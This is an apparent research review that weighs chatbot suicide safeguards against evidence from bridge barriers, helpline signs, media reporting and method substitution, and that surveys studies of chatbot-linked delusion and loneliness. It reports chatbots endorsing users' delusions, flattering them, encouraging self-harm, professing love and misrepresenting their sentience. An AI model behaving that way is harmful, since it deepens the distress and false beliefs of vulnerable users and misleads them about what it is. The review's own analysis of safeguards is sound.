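People in danger do look for information. *ChatGPT and suicide* (Michel, 2025) cites an American study in which 77% of patients hospitalised for suicidal thoughts or behaviour had made related searches online, covering both sources of help and methods of suicide. Details of a method may also bring it to mind more readily, which *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales* describes as greater "cognitive availability". In Frances's interview *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (2025), the clinical psychologist Ursula Whiteside argues that reducing access to a person's preferred method is among the most effective forms of prevention, and that chatbots must block that access every time.

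A fence stands between the person and the act, while a chatbot's refusal usually comes earlier, during planning, and cannot remove what the person already knows. The difference in timing may not matter much, since the barrier on the South Korean toll bridge seems to have deterred some people who were still making plans.

Encouragement from a chatbot is harder to compare with a physical means of suicide. In a survey of 3,466 American adolescents, 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*. These are self-reports, and "encouraged" could cover anything from explicit urging to sympathetic agreement. People can act without encouragement, so a safeguard that stops it removes an influence but doesn't restrict access to means. Timing matters for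 both, however. Whiteside describes a suicidal crisis as a state in which attention narrows to a single way of ending the pain, and which may ease within days or even hours. Agreement from a chatbot could do much more harm during the crisis than a week later.

Harm from long conversations may have no short peak for an obstacle to outlast. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* cites research in which flattering chatbots made users more confident in their beliefs and less willing to repair conflicts with other people. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that a chatbot's memory can help sustain a delusion across sessions. Alcohol is a better comparison here than a bridge, because the harm builds up with exposure. There is also no method to restrict if a delusion never leads to a suicidal act.

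The same person may grow isolated over months, reach a crisis, ask a chatbot about a suicide method and receive a sympathetic reply. A refusal at that point could prevent a death, but it would do nothing about the isolation.

### Four conditions for restricting means

Restricting access to a means prevents the most deaths when the crisis is brief, the means is lethal and specific, substitutes are hard to find, and the restriction works without the person at risk having to do anything. The table applies these conditions to the main safeguards.

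| Safeguard | Is the danger brief? | Does it withhold something lethal and specific? | Are substitutes hard to find? | Does it work without action by the user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing information about methods | Often | Specific, but not lethal in itself | Usually not | Yes |
| Blocking replies that encourage suicide | Often | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Crisis referral | Often | No | It withholds nothing | No |
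| Alert to a parent | Often | No, though a parent may remove means at home | It withholds nothing | Yes, once someone has linked the accounts |
| Transfer to a counsellor | Often | No | It withholds nothing | Usually not |
| Break reminder | No | No | It withholds nothing | No |
| Time limit | No | No | Usually not | Yes |
| Limits on flattery and emotional role-play | No | No | Usually not | Yes |
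| Age limit | Sometimes | No | Usually not | Yes, if the age check works |

No safeguard meets all four conditions. Refusing to give information about methods comes closest, but it fails where the same information is easy to find elsewhere. Someone who is refused an answer knows what is missing and may go looking for it. Blocking encouragement may prompt less of this searching, because a person may not notice that the chatbot isn't encouraging them.

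A refusal also has to last as long as the crisis. Saltz and Leibowicz report that OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, have both acknowledged that safety is harder to maintain over a long conversation than in a single reply. A fence stays the same height throughout a crisis, but a refusal that weakens is more like a partial barrier, and partial barriers have had mixed results.

Even where the mechanism is similar, the large reductions in deaths at bridges do not show how many deaths chatbot refusals would prevent. Researchers can count the deaths at a bridge before and after a barrier is built. To measure the effect of refusals in the same way, they would need to count deaths in which information from a chatbot played a part, and death records do not normally show that.

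### Barriers, signs, other people and media guidance

Barriers are one of several ways to prevent suicide at hotspots, which are accessible, usually public places where people often go to attempt suicide. In *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots*, Cox, Owens and colleagues (2013) found 14 studies of such places and sorted the measures into four kinds, each of which has a rough counterpart in a chatbot.

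| Measure at a hotspot | Counterpart in a chatbot | Findings at hotspots |
|---|---|---|
| Barriers that restrict access | Refusing information about methods, blocking dangerous replies and, more loosely, time and age limits | Fewer deaths in all nine studies |
| Signs and telephones that encourage people to seek help | Crisis referrals and helpline banners | Fewer deaths in all three studies, two of which included other measures |
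| Intervention by staff, police or volunteers | Alerts to parents, transfer to a counsellor | Fewer deaths in all three studies, all of which included other measures |
| Guidance for journalists | Rules and training on how the chatbot discusses suicide | Fewer deaths and attempts in the only study |

Two of the nine barrier studies concerned closed roads. A closed road may be a better model for a refusal than a fence is, because it makes a place harder to reach without sealing it off. At a cliff in New Zealand, police recorded 14 deaths in the ten years before the road closed, 11 of them confirmed suicides, and none in the two years it was closed. Police call-outs for threatened or attempted suicide roughly halved. The earlier rate would have produced only two or three deaths in two years, so the drop to zero could be due to chance. At an English site, suicides also fell to zero while the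 road was closed, but the closure lasted only six months.

A chatbot's crisis referral is comparable to a sign with a helpline number, and there is some evidence that such signs prevent suicides. After they were put up in 26 car parks in an English forest district, suicides in the car parks fell from 10 a year over the previous decade to 3.3 a year over the next three years. Suicides also fell across the district as a whole but did not change in comparable forest districts. At a bridge in Florida, there were 25 deaths in the three years before emergency telephones and a police presence were introduced and 19 in the three years after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

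People who call a helpline seem to benefit, since all nine studies of crisis lines in the review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* found less suicidal distress afterwards. Several of these studies compared callers before and after the conversation, though, and some callers might have grown calmer anyway. It is less certain that chatbot users will call. Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* argues that automatically giving people a helpline number can shame or frustrate them, especially if they already know the number and came to the chatbot for something else.

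Saltz and Leibowicz point out that a referral is not a safety plan, which is a document that a clinician and patient write together, listing warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and steps to make means harder to reach. A chatbot that helped a user ask a relative to lock medicines away would be promoting means restriction in its original sense, whereas one that only refused a request would not. This approach would depend on the user's cooperation, like a sign on a bridge, but once the medicines were locked away, the lock would work like a barrier.

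Intervention by other people has shown promising results, but they are hard to interpret. On an island in Hong Kong where visitors had died by suicide in holiday flats, a local programme combined a telephone hotline, training for gatekeepers and patrols. Deaths among visitors fell from 37 in just over four years to six in three and a half years, with no comparable change on similar islands. The yearly number of non-fatal attempts by visitors stayed about the same. At an English bridge, deaths fell from 8.2 to 4.0 a year after fencing and cameras were installed and staff took on a new safety role. Staff became more likely to step in when someone was in crisis, but the study could not separate their effect from the fence's.

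Chatbot companies have done the least with this kind of measure. As of February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that connected suicidal users directly to human support instead of just giving them a phone number. Parental alerts exist, but those in ChatGPT for Teens failed in testing. Direct handovers may help considerably. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research on adolescents with depression and anxiety in which a "warm handoff", where one provider personally connects the patient to the next, worked significantly better than an electronic referral. Whiteside wants chatbot companies to spend some of their funding on crisis services so that counsellors are available to take these handovers.

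Cox and colleagues conclude that only barriers have relatively strong evidence and that the other measures show promise. Some of the effect attributed to barriers may come from those other measures, because studies do not always record everything that happened at a site. In Toronto, for instance, a telephone crisis service accompanied a new barrier, but the original study did not mention it.

The only study of media guidance comes from Vienna. In the first half of 1987, when newspaper coverage was sensational, there were nine suicides and ten attempts on the city's underground railway. After journalists received guidelines on reporting, the numbers fell to two suicides and one attempt, and they stayed low until the study period ended in 1996. Numbers tend to fall after a peak even without intervention, but they do not usually stay low for nine years.

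### The comparison with media reporting

The Vienna result suggests a different model for chatbots. Newspapers, like chatbots, affect people through words, and the effect depends on which words they print. Researchers call the rise in suicides that follows harmful coverage the Werther effect, after the Goethe novel that supposedly led to imitative suicides in the 1770s. The protective counterpart is the Papageno effect, named for a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who is close to suicide when three boys remind him of other ways to cope.

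There is considerable evidence that media reports of suicide can cause harm. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) combined the 20 studies with the lowest risk of bias. Suicides rose by 13% after news of a celebrity's suicide (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%), typically over the following four weeks. Where reports named the method, suicides by that method rose by 30% (18% to 44%). General reporting on suicide had no clear effect, with a rate ratio of 1.002 for each additional article. Results varied widely between studies, and some publication bias was likely.

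These numbers are more direct evidence for withholding details of methods than the research on bridges is, because they concern information. They also count against a rule that chatbots should never discuss suicide, since general coverage did not appear to increase deaths. But the studies of general coverage typically followed people for only a day, and some types of coverage could still be harmful.

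The evidence for protection began with *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide*. Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues (2010) analysed 497 Austrian newspaper items, comparing suicide rates in each newspaper's main market before and after publication. Rates tended to fall after stories about people who had considered suicide and found another way to cope. They tended to rise after articles built around expert opinion, even though those articles contained the most features that guidelines recommend, such as helpline details and corrections of myths. The correlations were weak, at around 0.1, and this kind of comparison cannot establish cause. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a chatbot's reply by whether it contains the recommended components.

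Randomised trials later gave firmer evidence. *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues, 2022) pooled six trials in which 633 people with some vulnerability to suicide saw either a recovery story or unrelated material. The stories reduced suicidal thoughts by 0.22 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a recovery story had less suicidal thinking afterwards than about 59% of the comparison group. The stories had no clear effect on willingness to seek help, and the trials followed people for four weeks at most. *A “Papageno” Story Interview Suicide Prevention Intervention for Young Adults* reports that results also differ between videos.

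One natural experiment did measure deaths. In 2017 the American rapper Logic released a song in which a suicidal person calls the national helpline and begins to recover. *Association of Logic's hip hop song "1-800-273-8255"* (Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues, 2021) covers the 34 days when the song had the most public attention. The helpline received 6.9% more calls than expected, and there were about 245 fewer suicides, a 5.5% reduction (95% confidence interval 36 to 453 fewer suicides). The link with suicides was no longer statistically significant when the researchers added two smaller peaks of attention. If the effect is real, a helpline referral may work better as part of a story about someone who used it than as a phone number alone.

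The media comparison suits chatbots because a chatbot can produce both kinds of content, sometimes in the same conversation. The Austrian researchers noted that suicidal people often think in absolutes, and suggested that articles written in the same way may confirm that thinking. A chatbot can do this far more precisely than a newspaper. If a user writes that nothing will ever change, a chatbot that agrees is repeating the user's own thought, and it may do so again the next night. It could instead acknowledge the pain and gently question the conclusion, as Saltz and Leibowicz describe skilled clinicians doing.

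The media research suggests that companies should consider what a chatbot could offer in place of whatever its barriers withhold. *CR4T* (2026) takes up a related idea, using guardrails that rewrite a chatbot's replies to adolescents.

The media figures do not apply directly to chatbots either. The Werther effect is clearest for celebrities, whom many people admire and identify with, and a media report reaches a whole population at once. A chatbot's reply reaches one person, who has asked for it and may trust its source, so the effect could be larger or smaller. The recovery stories in the trials were about people, and a chatbot has not survived a suicidal crisis of its own. Whiteside suggests having chatbots pass on real accounts from survivors, which would be closer to what the trials tested than stories the chatbots made up.

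### Where a chatbot differs from a bridge

Critics of the comparison with bridges point out that a chatbot also helps people. For most people who cross a bridge, a barrier does little more than block part of the view, but a restricted chatbot may withhold support that someone in distress needs. Advocates of restrictions can reply that paracetamol is useful too, and that Britain limited pack sizes but kept it on sale.

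That reply works for narrow restrictions, because a user can get a good deal of help without any details of methods. It works less well when the safeguard ends the conversation, because the user then loses the help as well as the dangerous content. Companies had made different choices by February 2026, according to Saltz and Leibowicz. When its system flagged a prompt as high-risk, Google's Gemini gave crisis resources and did not continue the conversation. ChatGPT also directed users to help but kept talking, and offered "grounding" exercises, which bring a person's attention back to their immediate surroundings. Evidence from barriers gives some support for withholding dangerous content, but it cannot show that ending the conversation is better than replying carefully.

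Unlike a fence, which is the same for everyone, a chatbot also adapts to its user. Its replies depend on what the user has written, what the system remembers and which version of the model is running, so a safeguard that works in one conversation may fail in the next. Advocates can answer that regulators could test each new version with thousands of simulated users, and that the same flexibility lets a chatbot fit its help to the person. Both points are fair, but such tests measure replies, not deaths. Researchers learned what barriers do partly because a barrier stays the same for years, which gives them time to count deaths. If a company replaces its model every few months, evidence about its effect on users may be out of date before anyone can publish it.

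The last difference seems to favour chatbots. A bridge barrier has to obstruct everyone because it cannot detect who is in danger, whereas a chatbot can recognise many crises and could reserve its strictest safeguards for them, sparing other users. The company would then have evidence that a particular person was in trouble, which would give it a responsibility that no bridge operator has. Clinicians in that position have a legal duty of care, and Saltz and Leibowicz ask whether an AI system should likewise breach a user's privacy when the risk is imminent.

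But detectors miss some people in crisis, and Grok often gave harmful replies even when it had detected the danger. A sensible design would therefore withhold details of methods from everyone and use detection only to decide when to add a more careful conversation, an alert to a parent, or a counsellor.

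## How much of the harm does the chatbot cause?

Some chatbot users who suffer harm would have suffered it without a chatbot. Suppose 1,000 users suffer serious harm in a year, and 900 of them would have suffered it anyway. Removing everything harmful about the chatbot would then prevent at most 100 cases. If only 500 would have suffered it anyway, the maximum would be 500.

Epidemiologists call this share the attributable fraction. The formula is (RR − 1) / RR, where RR, the relative risk, is the users' risk of harm divided by the risk the same people would have faced without the chatbot. RR is 1.11 in the first example, which gives a fraction of 10%, and 2 in the second, which gives 50%. Nobody can observe the same people with and without a chatbot at the same time, so researchers estimate the risk without it from other people or other times.

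A chatbot that adds no harm could still prevent some, for example by connecting a person in crisis to a counsellor. But the case for safeguards would then depend on how much a chatbot can help, and advocates would lose the simpler argument that companies should stop doing harm.

### Cause, amplifier, symptom or bystander

Heavy chatbot use and distress often go together, which could happen in at least four ways.

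| Relation | What it means | Evidence it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The chatbot harms people who would otherwise have stayed well | Harm follows use even in people with no earlier illness. In trials, people get worse when they use a chatbot and better when they give it up |
| Amplifier | The chatbot worsens trouble that had already begun | Vulnerable users get worse than similar people who don't use chatbots. Trials find small effects on average and larger ones in some groups |
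| Symptom | Distress leads people to use chatbots | Distress comes before heavier use, but heavier use does not lead to more distress. Trials find no effect |
| Bystander | Something else, such as losing a job, leads to both, or they coincide by chance | The link disappears when researchers compare people in similar circumstances. Trials find no effect |

The chatbot's share of the harm may vary by type of harm and by person. A chatbot may also protect some users, which would lower the average harm measured in a trial and could hide harm to others.

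### Reports from people who say they were harmed

In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 reports that the Human Line Project, a support group, had collected through its website between August 2025 and February 2026. People describing their own experience submitted 95 of the reports, and relatives, partners, friends and others submitted 90. Pairs of clinicians coded each report and found descriptions consistent with delusional beliefs in 102. In 50 of those, the chatbot had endorsed the person's beliefs. Only three of all the reports clearly described a chatbot challenging them. More than half mentioned isolation, and about a fifth mentioned a hospital admission. Four of the reports from relatives and others described a death by suicide.

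Only 32.4% of the reports mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, but that figure is too low because the form for relatives and friends did not ask about one. Among people describing their own experience, 54.7% mentioned one, although only 8.4% had a diagnosis of a psychotic disorder. The clinicians judged that 44.9% of all the reports described a new mental illness, though they often disagreed before a third clinician made the final decision.

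Many of the people affected were already vulnerable, but few seem to have had a psychotic illness before. This pattern is more consistent with chatbot use amplifying a vulnerability than with it being the sole cause of the harm or merely a symptom of illness. The evidence is weak, though, because an illness can go undiagnosed for years. A manic episode may also lead someone to sleep little and talk to a chatbot all night, and the episode might have run the same course without the chatbot.

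Most of the 86 reports that include a start date for the harm place it between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory that carried over between conversations, and acknowledged that an update had made its GPT-4o model excessively sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with users and flatter them. A cluster of cases after these changes would also fit with the product contributing to the harm. But more people were using chatbots by then, and a form that collects reports from August 2025 onwards tends to attract accounts of recent events.

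Morrin and colleagues present the reports as a preliminary signal and do not use them to estimate how common such harm is or to determine what causes it. People submitted the reports because they already believed a chatbot had done harm, and nobody verified the accounts. There was also no comparison group of people who used chatbots without trouble or did not use them at all.

### Following users over time

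Repeat surveys of the same people can show whether distress or heavy use came first. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. The Stanford-led team asked how intensively people used chatbots, whether they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them. The team also measured well-being with six questions on topics such as loneliness, mood and life satisfaction.

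Chatbot use at the start of the study did not directly predict well-being a year later, after the researchers adjusted for initial well-being and later use. The estimates were −0.03 or −0.04 standard deviations, and none was statistically significant. The link was indirect, in that people who used chatbots more at the start tended to use them more a year later, and heavier use at that point was associated with lower well-being. The indirect effects were between −0.02 and −0.03. An effect of −0.03 would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 49th percentile.

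The second step in that chain is the weak one, because Zhang and colleagues measured later use and later well-being in the same survey. People may have turned to chatbots more because they had become unhappy. To test the result, the researchers simulated each person's use at some point between the surveys as a weighted average of the first and last measurements. The link between use and well-being stayed negative, but it weakened as they gave more weight to the earlier measurement. Either reverse causation or a real effect that fades quickly would produce that pattern, and the simulation cannot separate the two because it draws on the same two surveys.

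Only 37% of the original participants returned, largely because many had left the recruitment website. Less happy people were more likely to return, and intensive users were less likely to. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but their correction could not account for differences they had not measured.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, examined both directions more directly by surveying people four times over a year. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that the sample included 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, as expected if chatbot use is a symptom. But people who increased their social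 use also tended to feel more isolated four months later, which would not be expected if chatbot use were only a symptom.

Folk and Dunn found the second result when they used a single question about emotional isolation, but not when they used a broader measure of social connection. Answers to one question can change with a person's mood, while the broader measure may be too stable to change in four months. Folk and Dunn advise caution because their analyses were exploratory.

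In a smaller study, *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) followed up 114 adults a year after a five-week experiment to see what predicts problematic use, meaning use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with the rest of life. People's reasons for using AI predicted problematic use, especially when they went on to use it to manage their feelings or overcome difficulties. Loneliness and mental health conditions at the start of the experiment did not predict it.

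This is only tentative evidence that problematic use isn't simply something that happens to lonely or ill people. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect of loneliness, and only seven people scored above the midpoint of the scale. People who dropped out before the follow-up were more likely to have a mental health condition than those who stayed (74% against 47%), so the study lost many of the people most relevant to this question. The study also didn't measure problematic use at the start, so some of those with strong emotional motives may already have had a problem.

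The original experiment assigned some participants to talk to a chatbot about personal and emotional matters for at least ten minutes a day, while the others carried on as usual. A year later, Suh and colleagues found no reliable difference between the groups in loneliness, dependence or problematic use.

### Time with other people

A chatbot could make people lonelier by taking time they would have spent with others. In the Character.AI study, people whose later use was one standard deviation more intensive spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. An increase of one standard deviation in time in person was associated with an increase of about 0.14 in well-being. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about −0.02. Once the researchers accounted for this effect, the link between chatbot use and well-being was no longer statistically significant. But the first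 survey did not ask about time in person, so the study cannot show that this time fell.

Better evidence comes from *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked the main services. The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment ended, they were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. Their mood and broader well-being did not change significantly.

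About 84% of these people used ChatGPT most often for productivity, not companionship. Some said that during the two weeks they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. If asking a colleague a question also provides some social contact, using a chatbot instead can reduce that contact, even for people who don't treat it as a friend.

The result supports a small causal effect, but the experiment had some weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, which could have affected their answers about loneliness. They also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the most attached users may not have enrolled. About 26% of the comparison group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of those who stopped using AI for two weeks. The effect was larger for people who had held an account longer, but not for those who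 used AI more each day.

A chatbot may also change how people feel about their friends without reducing the time they spend with them. The longest experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. They had a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or none. Those with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, but spent just as much time with other people.

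Ibrahim and colleagues think the reason is that people compare the chatbot with other people. People with the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the chatbot, but the gap was only 0.13 points for those with the sycophantic version. Since both groups talked to a chatbot, the difference came from how it replied, not from chatbot use itself. In a separate experiment, 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic version over the other two, so companies have a commercial reason to offer it.

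### Trials of chatbots as companions

Researchers from OpenAI and MIT ran a four-week trial with about 1,000 people in 2025. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trial and a related study linked heavy use to loneliness, isolation and emotional dependence, mainly among the most isolated participants. Participants largely decided for themselves how much to use the chatbot, and the loneliest may have chosen to use it most, so the trial's random assignment does not show that heavy use caused these problems.

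De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, points out that the strongest studies of whether AI companions replace human company lack a comparison group without AI. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) included one in a smaller trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for 21 days, and found no overall effect on their social health or relationships. But people who saw the chatbot as more human reported larger effects on their social lives.

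That trial makes a large average effect over three weeks unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a small one. A simple comparison of two groups of about 90 people can reliably detect only differences of around 0.4 standard deviations or more, which is four times the effect on loneliness in the experiment where people gave up AI.

Chatbots can also relieve loneliness for a while. De Freitas describes experiments in which talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger. Over a week of daily use, the relief recurred but did not grow. Short-term relief is compatible with longer-term harm, since people may keep returning to something that makes them feel better for an hour without addressing the underlying problem.

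Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* by separating how much people liked a chatbot from how attached they became to it. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

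The warmer versions were initially 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but only four points more engaging by the twentieth session. Attachment did not fade in the same way. Users of the warmer versions reported an average of six points more sadness when conversations ended, and this gap widened over the month. Attachment was highest with moderately warm versions rather than the warmest ones. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

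Because participants were randomly assigned a version of the chatbot, this is good evidence that a chatbot's design can cause attachment. Attachment falls short of dependence, and a few points on a scale are far from the severe cases in the Human Line Project's reports. But the finding is hard to explain if chatbot use is only a symptom of other problems or has no effect, since the groups differed only in the chatbot they were given.

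### Why trials can miss rare harm

None of these trials was designed to measure suicide or the onset of psychosis, and such rare events hardly change an average. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 1,000, a trial with 1,000 chatbot users would have about a 37% chance of including no cases. Finding no cases in a trial of that size would still be compatible with a true risk of up to three in 1,000, which would amount to millions of people on a service as large as ChatGPT.

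The same uncertainty applies to the claim that chatbots cause many deaths. Case reports show that suicide and chatbot use can occur together, and the adolescents' reports of encouragement from chatbots show one way a chatbot could contribute. Neither provides the comparison needed to calculate how many deaths would not have happened without chatbots, so the attributable fraction for suicide is still unknown.

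### When user and chatbot strengthen each other's beliefs

Some researchers think "product or person?" is the wrong question to ask about delusion. Dohnány and colleagues compare the process to *folie à deux*, a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. In their account, a user raises a suspicion or a grandiose idea, and the chatbot agrees, partly because developers train models on human ratings and people tend to rate agreement highly. The user becomes more confident and expresses the idea more strongly. The chatbot bases its next reply on the conversation so far, including that stronger message, so its reply goes further too.

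Some people are more exposed to this loop than others. People with psychosis may form confident beliefs on little evidence, and isolated people have fewer friends who might disagree. Dohnány and colleagues tested the idea in about 300 simulated conversations, with one copy of an OpenAI model playing the chatbot and another playing a user with some degree of paranoia. Each copy's replies made the other's more paranoid. This shows how the model behaves, but real people's beliefs may not change in the same way as a simulated user's replies.

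In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed 390,447 messages from real conversations involving 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Another AI model labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. The researchers then estimated how strongly earlier delusional messages raised the odds that the next one would be delusional too. In their model, each message's influence fades exponentially. If λ is the rate of fading per turn, the influence halves every ln 2 / λ turns.

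| Influence | Turns until a push halves | Average increase in the odds of a delusional message |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages on the chatbot | 0.46 | 1.3 times |
| Chatbot's messages on the user | 0.81 | 1.5 times |
| User's earlier messages on the user | 2.40 | 1.5 times |
| Chatbot's earlier messages on the chatbot | 2.52 | 3.0 times |

The last column converts the averages from log-odds, the logarithmic scale that Mehta and colleagues used. A single message from the user influenced the chatbot much more than a single chatbot message influenced the user, but the effect faded sooner. The chatbot's earlier replies had the largest accumulated influence, on its own later ones, because a language model tends to stay consistent with what it has already written. The researchers' statistical model fitted the conversations much worse when they removed the chatbot's influence on the user.

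A better fit does not prove causation. The method tests whether chatbot messages help to predict what the user writes next, and a worsening illness could make both sides of the conversation more delusional even if the chatbot had no influence. The 19 people had all come forward because of harm, and the labels describe what they wrote, not how firmly they believed it. A controlled experiment would be more convincing, but inducing long delusional episodes would be unethical.

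*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) examined logs from users who reported harm and found that every user had met a chatbot that professed romantic love or close friendship and misrepresented its sentience or abilities. A company can change that behaviour whether or not the user was already ill. Mehta and colleagues also suggest testing whether a chatbot can recover after it has endorsed a delusion, since most tests check only whether it avoids endorsing one.

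If the feedback account is right, there may be no single answer to how much of the harm the chatbot causes. Suppose that serious delusions develop each year in two of every 10,000 people who use an agreeable chatbot but are not vulnerable, three of every 10,000 vulnerable people who do not use one, and 12 of every 10,000 vulnerable people who do. In that last group, removing the chatbot's influence would prevent nine of the 12 cases (75%), and removing the vulnerability would prevent ten (83%). These shares add up to more than 100% because most of the cases require both.

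An earlier history of risk, such as the one OpenAI describes in Adam Raine's case, does not rule out that a chatbot contributed to the harm, and proof that it did would not rule out other causes, such as illness, isolation or a lack of care. This reasoning applies only where the chatbot and the person's other problems interact. If a person in despair over a debt merely confides in a chatbot, it is better to address the debt first.

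## Does the harm move elsewhere?

A user who gets a refusal from one chatbot can open another within a minute. If the second has weaker safeguards, the refusal may prevent no harm and could even leave the user worse off. Opponents of bridge barriers have long raised the same objection. Researchers who tested it at bridges and for other physical means found that some deaths do shift to other places or methods, though usually far fewer than the restriction prevents. For chatbots, there is good evidence that some people move to other products, but almost none on how many do or what happens to them afterwards.

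### Nearby bridges and cliffs

*The effectiveness of structural interventions at suicide hotspots* (Pirkis, Spittal and colleagues, 2013) pooled nine studies of barriers, nets and road closures. Deaths at the restricted sites fell by 86%, but deaths by jumping at other sites in the same cities rose by 44% (95% confidence interval 15% to 81%). Across all sites, deaths by jumping fell by 28% (13% to 40%).

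The two percentages start from different numbers of deaths, so one cannot be subtracted from the other. In the studies that also counted deaths elsewhere in the city, deaths fell from about 3.4 a year to 0.5 at the restricted sites and rose from 2.8 to 3.6 at the other sites. The increase of 0.8 elsewhere offset just over a quarter of the 2.9 deaths a year that the restrictions prevented. These figures are simple averages, without the adjustments that Pirkis and colleagues made for differences between studies.

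Even a quarter may be too high. One of the larger studies in the pool came from Toronto, where deaths at nearby bridges rose by 63% in the years just after a barrier went up. Merli and Costanza report that the same researchers later found that the rise was short-lived and probably due to media reports about bridge suicides. Over the longer term, deaths at the nearby bridges were 20% lower than before the barrier.

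A later analysis by NICE, the English guidance body, pooled seven studies and found no significant increase at other sites. Steeg and colleagues report its rate ratio as 1.46 (0.84 to 2.54). This estimate is a 46% rise, almost exactly what Pirkis and colleagues found, but its interval runs from a 16% fall to a rise of more than 150%. The data were therefore too sparse to show whether deaths at other sites rose, fell or stayed the same.

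The best recent evidence is more reassuring. In *Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations*, Too, Shin and colleagues (2025), a team that also included Pirkis, pooled 16 of the 17 studies they found. Where authorities restricted access without adding other measures, deaths at similar sites nearby did not change (ratio 0.99, 0.72 to 1.38). Deaths at sites of a different or unspecified type rose by 19%, but the interval (0.90 to 1.58) includes no change. The team could not adjust for population growth, which would make displacement look larger than it was. But only six studies had data on nearby sites, and the interval for similar sites still allows for a rise of up to 38%.

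Deaths by the method used at the restricted sites fell by 23% across the areas studied, while suicides by all methods did not change significantly (0.97, 0.83 to 1.14). This does not show that people switched methods, because that method often accounts for only about 5% of suicides. A 23% fall in it would then lower the total by about 1%, which is far too little for these studies to detect.

Too and colleagues suggest two reasons why so few deaths move to other sites. People may know of a site only because others have died there, and may not think of a less famous one. The site may also have a personal meaning for them that no other place has. In an earlier Australian study by some of the same researchers, more than 70% of those who died at well-known sites had lived over 5 km away, which means many had chosen those sites over places closer to home.

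### Gas and pesticides

Counting deaths at other bridges does not detect people who switch to another method. Household gas is the most troubling example of such switching. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) compared suicide rates before and about ten years after suppliers began to make the gas less toxic. Suicides by gas fell in all 13 countries with usable data. Suicides by other methods rose by between 25% and 66% in eight of those countries (counting England, Wales and Scotland separately), fell in two and showed no clear change in three.

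Some of these increases were much too large for substitution to explain. In Belgium, the annual rate of suicide by gas fell by about 0.6 per 100,000 people between 1968–1972 and 1978–1981, while the rate by other methods rose by about 5.9. Even if everyone who would have died by gas had died by another method instead, they would account for only about a tenth of that rise, so something else was driving up suicide in Belgium. Lim and colleagues also point out that other potentially dangerous products were becoming more common in homes during those decades.

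England and Wales had a very different result, because gas had accounted for more than 40% of suicides there. Between 1962–1963 and 1970–1971, suicides by gas fell by 8.7 per 100,000 and the overall suicide rate fell by a third. Suicides by other methods rose by only about 0.7 per 100,000 over those years, although a comparison over a different period gives a larger rise, of 28%. According to *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012*, which discusses the British case, substitution was most apparent in women and younger men.

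Lim and colleagues tested for substitution across restrictions on gas, pesticides, medicines and vehicle exhaust. If every prevented death had reappeared by another method, a graph of one change against the other would have had a slope of −1. They found a slope of −0.06 (−0.25 to 0.14), so larger falls in the restricted method were not associated with larger rises in the others. This counts against wholesale substitution but does not show what share of deaths moved to other methods. Estimating that share would require predicting the change in other methods from the change in the restricted method, but the published equation does the reverse. The analysis also did not allow for trends that began before the restriction.

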